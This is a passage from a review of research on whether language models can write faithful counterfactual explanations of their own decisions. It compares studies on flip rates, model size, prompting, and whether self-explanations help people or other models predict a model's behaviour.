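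Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not require a model to learn how it would answer in another conversation. This is plausible, but they examined the reasoning of only one model, and written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines a model's output. A program could locate the boundary by running the model on a series of candidates, much as MiCE does with its classifier, so self-generated counterfactuals would be useful mainly if they made that search unnecessary.

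### Larger models and ordinary texts

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran the three-stage test on film reviews and natural language inference. They used ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and always classified the rewrite in a fresh context. The table averages their flip rates over three prompts.

| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
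|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 4.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3B | 45.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 8B | 90.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 70B | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 26.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 73.7% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 87.3% | 93.6% |

The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in flip rate.

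That average overstates the gains among larger models. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about three doublings, so the regression predicts a gain of 37 points, but Llama gained 25 points on inference and none on film reviews. Qwen's flip rates stayed level or fell slightly from 32 to 72 billion. Most of the effect of size therefore comes from the smallest models, which may fail for reasons unrelated to self-explanation. For example, a model that labels nearly every review positive will have a low flip rate however well it writes. Kalyvas and colleagues don't report how often each model gave each label.

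They also measured the share of each model's edits that fell within words people had marked as supporting the label. This share rose with model size, from 26–34% for the smallest model in each family to 50–59% for the largest. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models better identify the evidence behind their decisions. But the share measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and they did not compare it with the share for randomly placed edits, which would sometimes hit marked words by chance.

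### Asking for the reasons first

The three prompts differed in what the model received before it wrote the counterfactual. The first gave it only the text and the original label. The second kept the original classification in the conversation. The third was Bhattacharjee and colleagues' two-step prompt, which has the model identify the influential words first.

Asking the model to list the words first produced the closest edits in 15 of 20 comparisons and the best match with human evidence in 15. Keeping the conversation in context gave the highest flip rate in 12. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing words first makes explanations look better but reduces their faithfulness.

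The figures support this only in part. When the model listed the words first, the average flip rate was 62.9%, lower than the 65.4% when it had the conversation but slightly higher than the 61.8% with the plain prompt. Listing the words first beat the plain prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons. The conclusion fits best for Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, where listing the words first gave a lower flip rate than the plain prompt on both tasks.

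These models may have listed the words people would expect instead of those that drove the prediction. But smaller edits also tend to change fewer predictions, so the lower flip rate doesn't show that the lists were unfaithful.

### Why the two studies disagree about size

Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest influence on the quality of self-generated counterfactuals, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. The studies cover different ranges of size, which helps reconcile the two findings. Mayne and colleagues' smallest model has 27 billion parameters, close to the point where Qwen's flip rates level off. They also compared models from different developers, some of undisclosed size, so they couldn't isolate the effect of size within a family.

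The two tasks also require different knowledge. A model can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging". This small edit changes the meaning enough to take the text well past the boundary, so almost any competent classifier would change its prediction. The plain prompt refers to "the classifier" without telling the model that it is explaining itself. In the house task, general knowledge of houses gives only a rough answer, because whether 5,000 square feet is enough for a price above $1.5 million depends on the particular model.

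The measures differ too. Kalyvas and colleagues compare each edit with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have worked. Their results for large models therefore resemble the free-prompt results on the three small tasks, where flip rates were also high. Their results don't show whether a large model can find the smallest edit that works.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results fit this account, although they write that smaller models tend to succeed more often. In their table for the plain prompt, the larger model had the higher flip rate in 12 of 18 comparisons within the same model family, the smaller one had the higher rate in five, and they tied in one.

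Together, the three studies suggest that very small models often can't write a working counterfactual, while models with tens of billions of parameters usually can on simple classification tasks. None of the studies shows that even larger models are better at finding their own decision boundaries. Running the income and house-price tasks on one model family, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, would test whether they are.

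### Whether self-explanations help people predict a model

An explanation in ordinary prose might be useful even if the model can't write a minimal counterfactual. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. They showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The volunteers then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

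The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They made 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of change, so the gain in accuracy is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. They clearly became much more confident without becoming much more accurate, though part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the same question twice.

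The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the altered question, but could mislead when it included a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how it would answer a question about police officers.

When language models replaced the volunteers as judges, the explanations seemed far more useful, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But the judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so gains for a language model are poor evidence that people would benefit. Hong and Roth tested prose explanations, not rewrites, so their result doesn't measure how useful a self-generated counterfactual would be.

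### Evidence from newer models

All three rewriting studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, even the 2026 study by Kalyvas and colleagues, which tested older open models. Developers have since released several newer generations, and the failure rates above may not apply to them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested prose explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other language models predicted how each model would classify an input that differed from the original in one or two features, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

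gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanation also worked better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have a little information about their decisions that outside models lack.

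Size again had an uneven effect, with gains rising steadily in the Qwen 3 family but showing no clear trend among proprietary models. About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to what its explanation would have led a reader to predict.

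Other researchers train models to predict their own behaviour, an ability that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found lacking. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of cases in which a model did something unexpected, then edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a small computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

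They then trained models on such cases, giving each model its own earlier answer and a proposed edit and asking whether the edit would change its behaviour. The trained models made better predictions about new cases and about prompts from a different source. Training models to write full explanations gave weaker, mixed results. Learning to judge proposed edits is only part of learning to write counterfactuals, because the model must also find a good edit itself.

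A further problem is that such training can change the behaviour the model learns to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on fixed explanations of its original behaviour, then checks whether its new explanations better match the original model or the retrained one. It reports that they better match the retrained model, even though the training examples describe only the original.
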